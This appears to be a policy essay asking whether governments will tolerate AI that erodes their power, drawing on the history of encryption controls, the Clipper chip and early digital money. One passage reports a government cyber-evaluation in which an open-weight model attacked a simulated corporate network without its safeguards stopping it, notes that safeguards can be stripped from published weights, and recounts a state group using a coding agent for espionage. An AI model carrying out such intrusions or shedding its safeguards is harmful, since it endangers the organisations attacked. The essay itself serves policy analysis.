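# Will states tolerate AI that erodes their power? The record of encryption and cryptocurrency

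## What governments stand to lose, and three ways they respond

Strong encryption scrambles messages so that only people with the right key can read them. Cryptocurrency is digital money people can hold and send without a bank. Each weakened a power that governments had long exercised through institutions under their authority, such as telephone companies that could connect a wiretap and banks that could freeze an account. Since 1976, when researchers first published a way for strangers to agree on a secret over a line others could listen to, governments have banned such technologies, bargained over them, secretly weakened them, sponsored them and, in some places, stopped resisting them.

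Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem. Some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download and run. Others keep their models on their own computers, and in some fields those models match what a state's own agencies can do. No one yet knows whether governments will tolerate either, but encryption and cryptocurrency offer half a century of evidence on how states behave when a technology takes something from them.

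### Monetary power and surveillance power

Monetary power is a state's ability to issue money, tax, enforce sanctions and capital controls, and see payments.

Issuing money earns an income called seigniorage. A central bank's notes are debts on which it pays no interest, and seigniorage is the interest it earns on the assets it holds against them, most of which do pay interest (National Bank of Belgium, *Where does the National Bank obtain its income?*). Many people mistake it for the difference between a note's face value and the cost of printing it. The Federal Reserve's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?* (2025) puts the variable cost of printing a $100 note at 11.3 cents. In the year to 28 February 2026 the Bank of England (2026) had £96.2 billion of notes in circulation, spent £26 million on producing notes, and paid the British government £3,808 million. If people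 held a private token instead of those notes, the government would lose the income, and a private issuer might collect it.

Taxation depends on knowing who paid whom. In the United States, employers and other payers report their payments to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS receives more than 5 billion such reports a year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) notes that how accurately people declare their income closely tracks third-party reporting. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) puts misreporting at 1 percent for wages and 55 percent for the income of non-farm business owners, on which third parties report little or nothing. A payment system without employers, banks or brokers would push more income towards the higher rate of misreporting.

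Sanctions also work through banks. In August 2026 the American government proposed a rule to cut off the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, Egypt's second-largest bank, from the American financial system, as Hussein and Amiri (2026) reported in *US targets Egyptian bank's UAE branches*. The rule would forbid American banks to keep correspondent accounts for those branches. Foreign banks use such accounts to send and receive dollars. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*, the branches had processed about $1.8 billion in two and a half years for 103 companies that may belong to Iran's hidden banking networks. Cryptocurrency can help get around such restrictions. Al-Monitor (2026) lists it among Iran's means of evasion, along with front companies and alternative trade routes, which are much older than Bitcoin.

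Capital controls limit how much money people may move out of a country. In June 2015, as depositors emptied their accounts, Greece closed its banks, limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day and stopped most transfers abroad. The government could do this quickly because a few banks held the deposits and obeyed its orders.

Surveillance power is a state's ability to read communications, which wiretaps provide, and to learn who speaks to whom. Judges in the United States authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Investigators reported encryption in 525 of them and could not read the messages in 486 of those, more than nine in ten. The figures exclude wiretaps under the foreign intelligence law and any that investigators never requested because they expected nothing readable. Still, encryption appeared in fewer than a third of the reported cases,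 so it has made wiretaps much less effective but not useless.

Encrypting a conversation does not by itself remove evidence of who contacted whom, since a company that delivers a message usually has to know where to deliver it. In 1976 Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. They had a telephone company attach a pen register to his line, which records the numbers dialed but not the words spoken. It recorded a call to her home, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that the police had needed no warrant.

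### Suppression, co-option and accommodation

A government that sees one of these powers slipping can respond in three ways.

- To **suppress** is to ban, prosecute or block a technology so that people do not use it.
- To **co-opt** is to let a technology spread while bending it, or the firms that supply it, to the state's own ends.
- To **accommodate** is to accept a loss of control and stop trying to reverse it.

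A measure is suppression if it aims to stop people using the technology, even if it fails. It is co-option if people may go on using the technology but the state gains some hold over it or some benefit from it, such as a copy of the keys, the names of customers, a power to freeze accounts, or a new buyer for its debt. The state has accommodated when it does neither and officials know what they have lost and have stopped trying to recover it.

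The test applies to what a government does, whatever its ministers say. A licence that no applicant can obtain is a ban. Co-option can be secret, as when an agency plants a weakness in a product that the public believes is secure. A government that has not yet noticed a technology, or is still drafting its law, has not accommodated it. This last distinction is the hardest to draw in practice, because for a while outsiders cannot tell a government that will act later from one that has given up trying to control the technology.

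The test also applies to each measure separately, because a state may use all three responses at once. A government can prosecute the operator of a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a cryptocurrency payment. It can license the exchanges where people swap coins for ordinary money, on condition that they record who their customers are. Meanwhile, it can leave alone people who keep coins on a laptop. The mixer's operator and the exchange are both control points, meaning people, firms, machines or materials that a technology depends on and that a state can reach. An exchange is also an intermediary, a firm that stands between users and the technology. Whether a technology has control points matters a great deal, and depends largely on how the technology works.

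### Public keys, blockchains and weights

For most of history, two people who wanted to write in cipher had to share a secret key beforehand, and anyone who intercepted it could read their messages. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient's software makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

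A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, fits on the back of an envelope.

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 together with a second number, 3.
2. She works out her private key from the primes. Subtracting one from each and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20, and she needs a number that, multiplied by the published 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. Seven will do, since 3 × 7 = 21.
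3. A stranger who wants to send her the number 4 cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and finds the remainder: 4.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To find the private key, 7, he would have to split 33 into its primes, which is easy with a number this small, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. Multiplying those primes is quick, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can recover them from the product. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company that carries a message cannot give the police a readable copy.

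The same method used in reverse produces a signature. The owner of a private key transforms a message with it, and anyone can use the public key to check that only the owner could have done so. Cryptocurrencies depend on these signatures. Reason's *How Will Bitcoin Lead to More Freedom?* calls a blockchain "a type of shared public database", and in Bitcoin it replaces a bank's ledger. To pay someone, the owner of a coin signs an instruction assigning it to the recipient's public key and sends it to a network of computers. Each computer checks that the signature is valid and that the owner has not already spent the coin. Some of the computers, called miners, gather valid payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation. The winner adds the block to the chain and receives new coins. Every block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone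 who wanted to change an old payment would have to redo the puzzles for all the blocks since.

No bank approves a Bitcoin payment, and no head office can be ordered to freeze it. But every payment is permanently public. The ledger shows keys instead of names, and an investigator who learns who holds a key can see that person's past payments with it. Bitcoin therefore weakens one part of a government's monetary power, the ability to stop payments, more than it weakens the ability to see them.

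An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own or its partners' computers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without permission, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

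AI models can be too large to run on ordinary devices, a limit that encryption software never had. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes. Running the model at a useful speed takes a bank of specialised processors, whereas an encryption program runs on any phone.

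### Two ways in which AI may take power from governments

AI can affect monetary and surveillance power, but it more directly threatens an advantage that states have rarely had to name, their ability to do things that private people cannot. It may erode that advantage in two separate ways.

One way AI could erode state power is through tools that anyone can run outside state control. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to let more people carry out a given attack, because software would do work that used to need skilled labour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by British and American government evaluators of Kimi K3, a model with published weights, in a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. It crossed the whole network in one of ten attempts,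 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Models with published weights therefore trail the best closed models at this work, but anyone with the hardware can already use them to do some of it.

Open-weight models also leave governments without a developer who can notice misuse. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic could notice this because it ran the model as its own service. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no such trail with a developer.

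Open-weight models weaken Washington's control over who uses advanced AI, but they may strengthen governments that Washington could otherwise cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that, for a country without an AI industry, these models are "a hedge that no producer government can switch off".

Power may also pass to private companies whose systems rival a state's. Anthropic reported that a preview version of its most advanced model had found, on its own, critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Intelligence agencies employ specialists to look for such flaws, and a company that can find many of them has to decide whom to tell first. Woodward and Rogoyski analyze these companies using a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that whoever controls the hub of a network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through. Farrell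 and Newman had in mind states that exploited hubs such as the financial messaging system, but in AI the hub is a handful of products owned by private firms.

Such a firm has premises, staff and a bank account, so its home government can easily enforce orders against it. In June 2026, for example, the United States ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before foreigners could use its two most advanced models. Other governments have no comparable power over the firm. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China, so a ministry in Paris or Nairobi that relies on one depends on both a foreign company and that company's government. Published weights present nearly the opposite problem, because no single firm can withdraw them once copies have spread.

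### A prediction that could fail

The argument over whether states can withstand such technologies is older than the web. In December 1987 the physicist Timothy May met the entrepreneur Phil Salin, who was building an online market for expertise. May wanted an anonymous market for trade secrets instead, and wrote in his notes that it would be a "technological means of undermining all governments". He answered the objection that governments would not allow it by saying that technology would probably make it inevitable. Salin expected markets to crowd out government bureaucracies gradually and doubted that anyone could simply escape the state. His colleague Chip Morningstar, recalling those doubts to Reason, said the establishment has "a long history of confronting new challenges and somehow having its way".

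Both positions are too loose to test. Someone who believes that "governments will not tolerate AI that erodes their power" can always answer that the crackdown is still to come, or count any regulation as control. A testable version is that once a state's officials have publicly recognised that a kind of AI takes power from the state, and the state can reach a control point on which that AI depends, the state will suppress or co-opt it within about five years. Co-option means that the state gains power over the models or their makers that it would otherwise lack, or uses them for some purpose of its own. Ordinary taxes and consumer protection do not count.

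The prediction fails if the United States or China, each with AI companies and data centres on its own soil, identifies the danger and then leaves the models alone for that long. It would also be wrong about the mechanism, though not necessarily about governments' intentions, if a state stamped out a model without having a control point it could use. The rule covers only states that can reach a control point, so it allows for accommodation by others. Anyone who relies on that exception has to show which control points were missing before the state gave up, rather than infer their absence from the fact that it did.

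## Encryption becomes public, 1976 to 2000: export controls, the Clipper chip and the retreat

Until the 1970s the American government had almost no competition in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, led the field in secret, and other governments bought most of the cipher equipment on the market. Then banks began to move money by computer, and IBM built a cipher for a cash-dispensing system. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, publicly asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. A modified version of IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

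### The 56-bit compromise

DES uses a single shared key of 56 bits, each a one or a zero. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, an attack called brute force. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so whoever chooses the key length decides how much computing the attack could take.

The Bureau had asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates, and critics soon accused the agency of sabotaging the winner. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering but found that it had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), records the NSA has since declassified show that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, said in 1979 that the charge of weakening DES was "totally false".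 He later told the magazine that he had wanted a cipher that would keep out everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

The NSA apparently did make DES stronger against mathematical shortcuts. The Senate committee's staff found that the agency had helped indirectly with the cipher's internal tables, and IBM withheld some of its design criteria at the agency's request. In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack and found DES unusually resistant to it. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained in 1994 that the designers had known about the method twenty years earlier and kept quiet. DES was therefore an early case of co-option, because it protected a bank against thieves and competitors but left it open to an attack that only a government could afford.

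Estimates of the time and money that attack would take varied widely. At a workshop in August 1976, the Bureau's officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day.

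### Pressure on academic cryptographers

In November 1976, while the Bureau was settling on DES, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. The NSA regarded their technique as classified, although the two men had worked it out without access to secrets.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had written on his own initiative. When Hellman asked for advice, Stanford's lawyer told him that the university would defend him but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. That October Hellman presented his students' papers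 himself to shield them, and the government took no action.

The government did act against inventors who applied for patents. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a secrecy order that the Patent Office sent in 1978 to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. Under the order, he faced two years in prison if he disclosed his own encryption device to anyone but federal agents. After protests, the Patent Office withdrew the order within months, along with a similar one against three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler.

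Inman then had his staff draft a law to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress did not want it. The NSA also tried to influence the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research. The foundation agreed to let the agency review grant proposals but reserved the right to fund them anyway. This review had missed the most important project, RSA. The agency had approved a grant that Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used to develop it, and the agency's internal history says the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 readers wrote in to ask for the technical report.

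Inman finally settled for a voluntary system, in which researchers from the early 1980s could send papers to the NSA before publication and could ignore its advice. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and resolved both cases amicably. Its officials still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. According to Stanford Magazine, the arrangement lasted a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

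The agency had little leverage over these researchers, who needed no licence or rare material and, if they had tenure, no one's permission. Companies that wanted to sell encryption had more to lose.

### Encryption as a munition

The United States applied the same export rules to encryption as to rocket launchers. An American company could make and sell any cipher within the country but needed a licence from the State Department to export one. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, describes the resulting conflict between the NSA, which needed to intercept foreign messages, and American businesses, which wanted both security and foreign customers. *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary from the same study, records that the Clinton administration did not seek a law against using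 encryption within the United States.

No domestic law restricted Americans' use of encryption, and the US government hardly needed one, because its export controls also weakened many of the products sold to Americans. In 1992 software publishers negotiated quick export approval for products that used keys of no more than 40 bits. Maintaining a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans cost money and confused customers, so many companies sold the weak version to everyone or left strong encryption out altogether.

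In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, showed how weak 40-bit keys were by breaking DES, which used longer 56-bit keys. American officials had been saying that breaking a single DES message would take months on a network of computers worth millions of dollars. The EFF spent less than $250,000 on a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to thousands of custom chips, and entered it in a public codebreaking contest. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. Rambus notes that most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less.

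At 88 billion keys per second, testing all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys would take 12.5 seconds. The times below assume that the machine could test keys for every cipher as quickly as it did for DES.

| Key length | Who used or wanted it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported American software from 1992 | 12.5 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 53 minutes |
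| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's starting point for DES | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | PGP and the domestic versions of web browsers | More than 100 billion billion years |

On average, an attacker must search half the possible keys to find the right one, but the EFF was lucky and found it after about a quarter. Six months later, EFF (1999) reported that the machine and volunteers worldwide had broken another DES message in under 23 hours, searching 240 billion keys a second.

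Some companies looked for a way to satisfy both the NSA and their customers. In 1996 Lotus gave foreign buyers of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but the software sent 24 bits of the key with every message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search at most 2⁴⁰ keys, while anyone else had to search up to 2⁶⁴, about 17 million times as many.

### The Clipper chip

By then the government had already tried a more ambitious version of the same bargain. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would buy it, and that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement with built-in access for wiretaps. AT&T agreed to use the replacement and recalled the original model, and in return the government promised to buy the new one.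 EPIC (1993), a government briefing that a privacy group later obtained, put the planned purchase at 9,000 units for about $9 million. Officials hoped to pay with money the Justice Department had confiscated from criminals.

The White House announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key for the authorities. Manufacturers could export products that contained the chip, although its cipher, Skipjack, was far stronger than anything else they could sell abroad.

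1. Each chip received a serial number and an 80-bit "unit key" at manufacture. Two federal agencies each held one share of the unit key. If a key were 1011 and one agency held the random string 0110, the other would hold 1101. Comparing the two digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, gives back 1011. One share alone reveals nothing.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, with which the chips encrypted the conversation.
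3. The sending chip also transmitted a law-enforcement access field (LEAF) of 128 bits. This held the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
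5. Police with a wiretap could decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. They took it to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority, combined the two shares into the unit key, recovered the session key and listened to the call.

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, obtained a card from the NSA that used a close relative of the Clipper chip, and looked for a way to use Skipjack without handing over a key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes one. The receiving chip did not know the caller's unit key, so it could not tell whether the LEAF contained the real session key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which a string of random bits had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheat could keep feeding random strings to his own card until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real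 LEAF. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and key.

Each test took 38 thousandths of a second, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. Blaze conceded that this was far too slow for telephone calls, the government's main concern, but it was tolerable for email or stored files, and sixty cards working together could cut it to under 45 seconds. Two users who had both altered their software needed no search, because the receiver could generate a LEAF for itself. The attack defeated only the government's access and did not let anyone read other people's messages. A longer checksum would have stopped the random search, but it would have required redesigning much of the system.

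NIST (1994), the renamed Bureau of Standards, replied that the technology still met its basic objective and was voluntary in any case. But because Clipper was voluntary, criminals could buy something else, and the case for it had rested on its being so convenient and strong that even they would use it. The public already knew that the chip had a secret cipher and a government key when Blaze's finding reached the front page of the *New York Times*. They now learned that a determined user could use the cipher without giving the government access.

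Hardly anyone bought the device. Blaze writes in his notes to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was its only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. He has since argued that key escrow would have failed even without his attack, and I see no reason in the sales record to doubt him. His reasons are that it required a special chip when software could do the same work almost for free, and that it created a database of keys that every foreign spy would want to steal.

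### The wiretap law that worked

In October 1994, with Clipper already in trouble, President Clinton signed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had complained that digital switches and mobile telephones were making wiretaps harder to install. The act required telephone companies to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police, along with the numbers dialed, when they received a lawful order. Congress authorised $500 million to refit old equipment, and courts could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

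The companies argued with the FBI over technical standards for years and missed the original 1998 deadline, but they eventually complied. In 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. CALEA succeeded because it applied to a modest number of licensed companies that could not move abroad. Their customers did not have to buy anything, and most never noticed the change, whereas Clipper needed millions of people to choose a more expensive product that differed from its rivals in letting the police listen.

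Congress made a concession on encryption in exchange for this success. A telephone company has to decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The act also exempted "information services", which included email. CALEA therefore secured access to the networks, but people could still use encryption to make the messages they sent over them unreadable.

### PGP and the printed book

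Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, had already given them the means to do so. In 1991 the Senate considered a bill with a clause urging communications providers to ensure the government could obtain readable messages. Zimmermann hurried to finish a program for encrypting email on home computers before such a law could pass. He called it Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away that June. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and within days people were using it abroad. Programmers in New Zealand and the Netherlands helped write the second version, which used a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland.

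In 1993 the Customs Service began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without filing charges or explaining why. Convicting him would not have recalled the copies already in circulation. No court ever decided whether posting a program online counted as exporting it.

Meanwhile his supporters had found a gap in the export rules, which did not restrict printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program legally outside the United States. The EFF published the plans for its DES machine on paper for the same reason, and COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* describes how a research group in Leuven, Belgium, scanned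 them into a computer.

### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit tested whether the government could forbid Americans to send a program abroad as a file when they could mail the same text as a book. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms licence. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's help. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no court could review a refusal. They stressed that they were not protecting all software.

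That opinion no longer counts as precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench. The government then changed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a lower court dismissed the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mostly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. But it held that the government may regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough and the burden on speech is no greater than necessary. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful.

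So *Junger* established that source code receives some constitutional protection, and the argument in *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. Neither case produced a lasting ruling that export controls on encryption are unconstitutional, and neither addressed anything like the weights of an AI model, which people cannot read the way they can source code.

### France's domestic restrictions

The United States never restricted the use of encryption at home, though it came close. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required every new encryption product sold in the country to give the authorities immediate access, but the full House never voted on it.

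France had long gone further. It treated cipher equipment as war material, and a 1990 law still required people to get permission before using encryption to keep a message secret. In 1996 the government offered a compromise like Clipper. People could use strong encryption freely if they deposited their keys with an approved company, which would hand them over to the authorities on request.

In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, abandoned that plan, saying that the law greatly restricted encryption without helping the authorities fight crime effectively. A decree in March allowed anyone to use keys of up to 128 bits, and in 2004 parliament removed the remaining limits on use. France had the legal power that American officials lacked, and no First Amendment. It still could not easily find people who downloaded a foreign program, while businesses that obeyed the law went without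 protection. This suggests that constitutional rights were not the main obstacle to suppression.

### Why the United States gave way

The American government retreated in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The government was still trying to co-opt companies, so it let them export products with longer, 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally in 1998 and retreated from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the rule took effect in January 2000.

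The National Research Council's report probably influenced the first stage. Tech Monitor summarised its advice as making 56-bit DES easy to export and not aggressively promoting escrow. Most of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, so it was hard for officials to claim that these critics hadn't seen the secret evidence. The administration followed the advice on key length but ignored the advice on escrow. It dropped the escrow condition for DES about two months after the EFF showed that a small charity could break the cipher.

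Companies argued that foreign competitors would sell whatever encryption American companies could not export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count showed that knowledge of strong encryption had spread abroad, but not that customers were choosing foreign products, since most people used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system. Foreign products made the export controls harder to defend, but they do not explain why the government gave way in 1999, because they had existed for years while the controls went on working.

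Money and politics explain more of the retreat. An industry group had forecast in 1995 that export controls could cost American companies $60 billion by 2000. The group had an interest in exaggerating, but the government wanted American firms to dominate online commerce, and 40-bit keys were too weak to secure it. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to free encryption exports, and Vice President Al Gore was seeking the technology industry's support for his presidential campaign. If the administration had not relaxed the controls, Congress might well have done so.

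The court cases best explain why the new rule let people post freely available source code online without a licence, which Bernstein and Junger had sued to do. A government that feared losing in the Ninth Circuit had good reason to remove their grievance first. The lawsuits had much less bearing on commercial products, which no appeals court had protected.

Europe influenced the American retreat mainly at the end. In 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to cover strong encryption. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) recounts that the European Union undid much of this in 2000 by abolishing controls on trade in encryption among its members. The Clinton administration then matched the policy for exports to the Union and several other allies. The European decision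 came months after the January rule, so it can explain only this last step.

In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that the government could safely relax its controls on encryption because it had let companies collect vast amounts of personal data, which it could then obtain from them. She admits that she has no hard proof that officials reasoned this way, but her account fits what followed. Businesses quickly encrypted card payments, while the big email providers left messages readable on their own computers, and the NSA turned to weakening encryption covertly.

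The police also lost very little from the retreat at first, because few people used encryption. Inman recalled that strong encryption had been available for years with almost no demand for it outside governments. In 2010, according to Blaze, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them. By 2025 it was stopping them in hundreds of cases a year.

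### The controls that survived

The January 2000 rule left many export controls in place. Companies still had to submit many products for review before exporting them and to report some sales afterwards. They needed licences to sell certain products to foreign governments, and they could not sell to countries under American embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. Encryption built for military use stayed on the munitions list. People who posted source code no longer needed permission, but they had to tell the government where to find it. For standard ciphers, that duty lasted until 2021.

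## Private digital money before Bitcoin, 1990 to 2013

Public-key encryption also made it possible for a bank to issue digital money it could not trace. David Chaum, a cryptographer at Berkeley, worked out how in 1982. Over the next thirty years, several entrepreneurs tried to sell private money to the public. Chaum's company went bankrupt, American prosecutors shut down three of the others, and PayPal became one of the largest payment companies in the world.

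### A coin the bank cannot recognise

Every card payment gives a bank a record of who paid whom, when and how much. Writing in *Scientific American* in 1992, Chaum acknowledged that such records can help a customer with a good payment history get credit at a shop that has never seen her. But thieves with a stolen card number can exploit the same history. Cash leaves no such record, and Chaum wanted an electronic equivalent.

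Chaum's coin was a random serial number with a bank's digital signature on it. If the bank could see the numbers it signed, it could record each one and recognise it when a shop deposited the coin. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) prevented this by having the customer disguise the number before sending it to the bank. He compared this to putting a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip without the bank seeing it.

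In the arithmetic, multiplication takes the place of the envelope. Suppose the bank uses the toy RSA keys described earlier, publishing 33 and 3 and keeping 7 secret.

1. The customer picks a serial number, 5, and a secret multiplier, 2. She cubes the multiplier to get 8, multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 7.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs what she sent. It raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
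3. She divides 28 by her multiplier and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on 5.
4. She gives a shop the pair 5 and 14. The shop cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 5, so it knows that the bank signed the coin.
5. The shop sends the pair to the bank, which checks that nobody has spent coin 5 before and credits the shop with a dollar.

The bank has seen 7 and 28 from the customer, and 5 and 14 from the shop, but it cannot link the two pairs. A coin numbered 13 with a multiplier of 4 would also have produced a 7 at the first step, because 13 × 64 is 832, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. Other coins also have multipliers that fit. A faster computer would help someone trying to break DES, but it would not help here, because the bank's records give it no reason to pick one coin over another.

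Only the payer was anonymous. A shop had to deposit its coins in its own account, so the bank, and a tax inspector with the right papers, could see its takings. The bank still had to approve every payment.

### DigiCash and its 5,000 customers

Chaum founded DigiCash in Amsterdam around 1990 and licensed its software to banks, which issued digital coins in ordinary currencies. Mark Twain Bank of St Louis began issuing them in 1995, and several larger banks, including Deutsche Bank, followed. Mark Twain signed up about 5,000 customers in three years. Its new owner, a big issuer of credit cards, dropped the system in 1998, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy that November.

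Chaum later told *Forbes* that he could not get enough shops without customers, or enough customers without shops. Former colleagues blamed him for turning down offers from larger companies, reportedly including Microsoft. Credit cards were probably the bigger obstacle. Browsers already encrypted card numbers, customers could dispute fraudulent charges, and few people would go to any trouble to hide their purchases from their bank.

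There is no sign that a government contributed to DigiCash's failure. European central bankers had recommended in 1994 that only banks should issue prepaid electronic money, but DigiCash's customers were banks anyway. In the United States, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1996 against regulating electronic money too early. This does not show that governments would have tolerated untraceable payments on a large scale, because they never had to decide.

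### e-gold

e-gold did find customers. Douglas Jackson, a cancer doctor in Florida, and Barry Downey, a lawyer, launched it in 1996. Each account held a quantity of gold in a vault, and customers paid one another by transferring ownership of it over the web. Stanford University's *E-Gold* (2010), a student project, notes that nobody could reverse a transfer, so a customer who had been cheated had no remedy. Independent exchangers swapped e-gold for dollars. By 2005, according to the economist Kevin Dowd in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *New private monies can outcompete government monetary systems*, only PayPal was bigger.

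Anyone with a working email address could open an account. A federal grand jury indicted e-gold, an affiliated company and their three owners on 24 April 2007, after an investigation of two and a half years. The Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting* (2007) lists four charges:

- conspiracy to launder money
- conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business
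- running such a business in breach of federal law
- transmitting money without a licence in the District of Columbia

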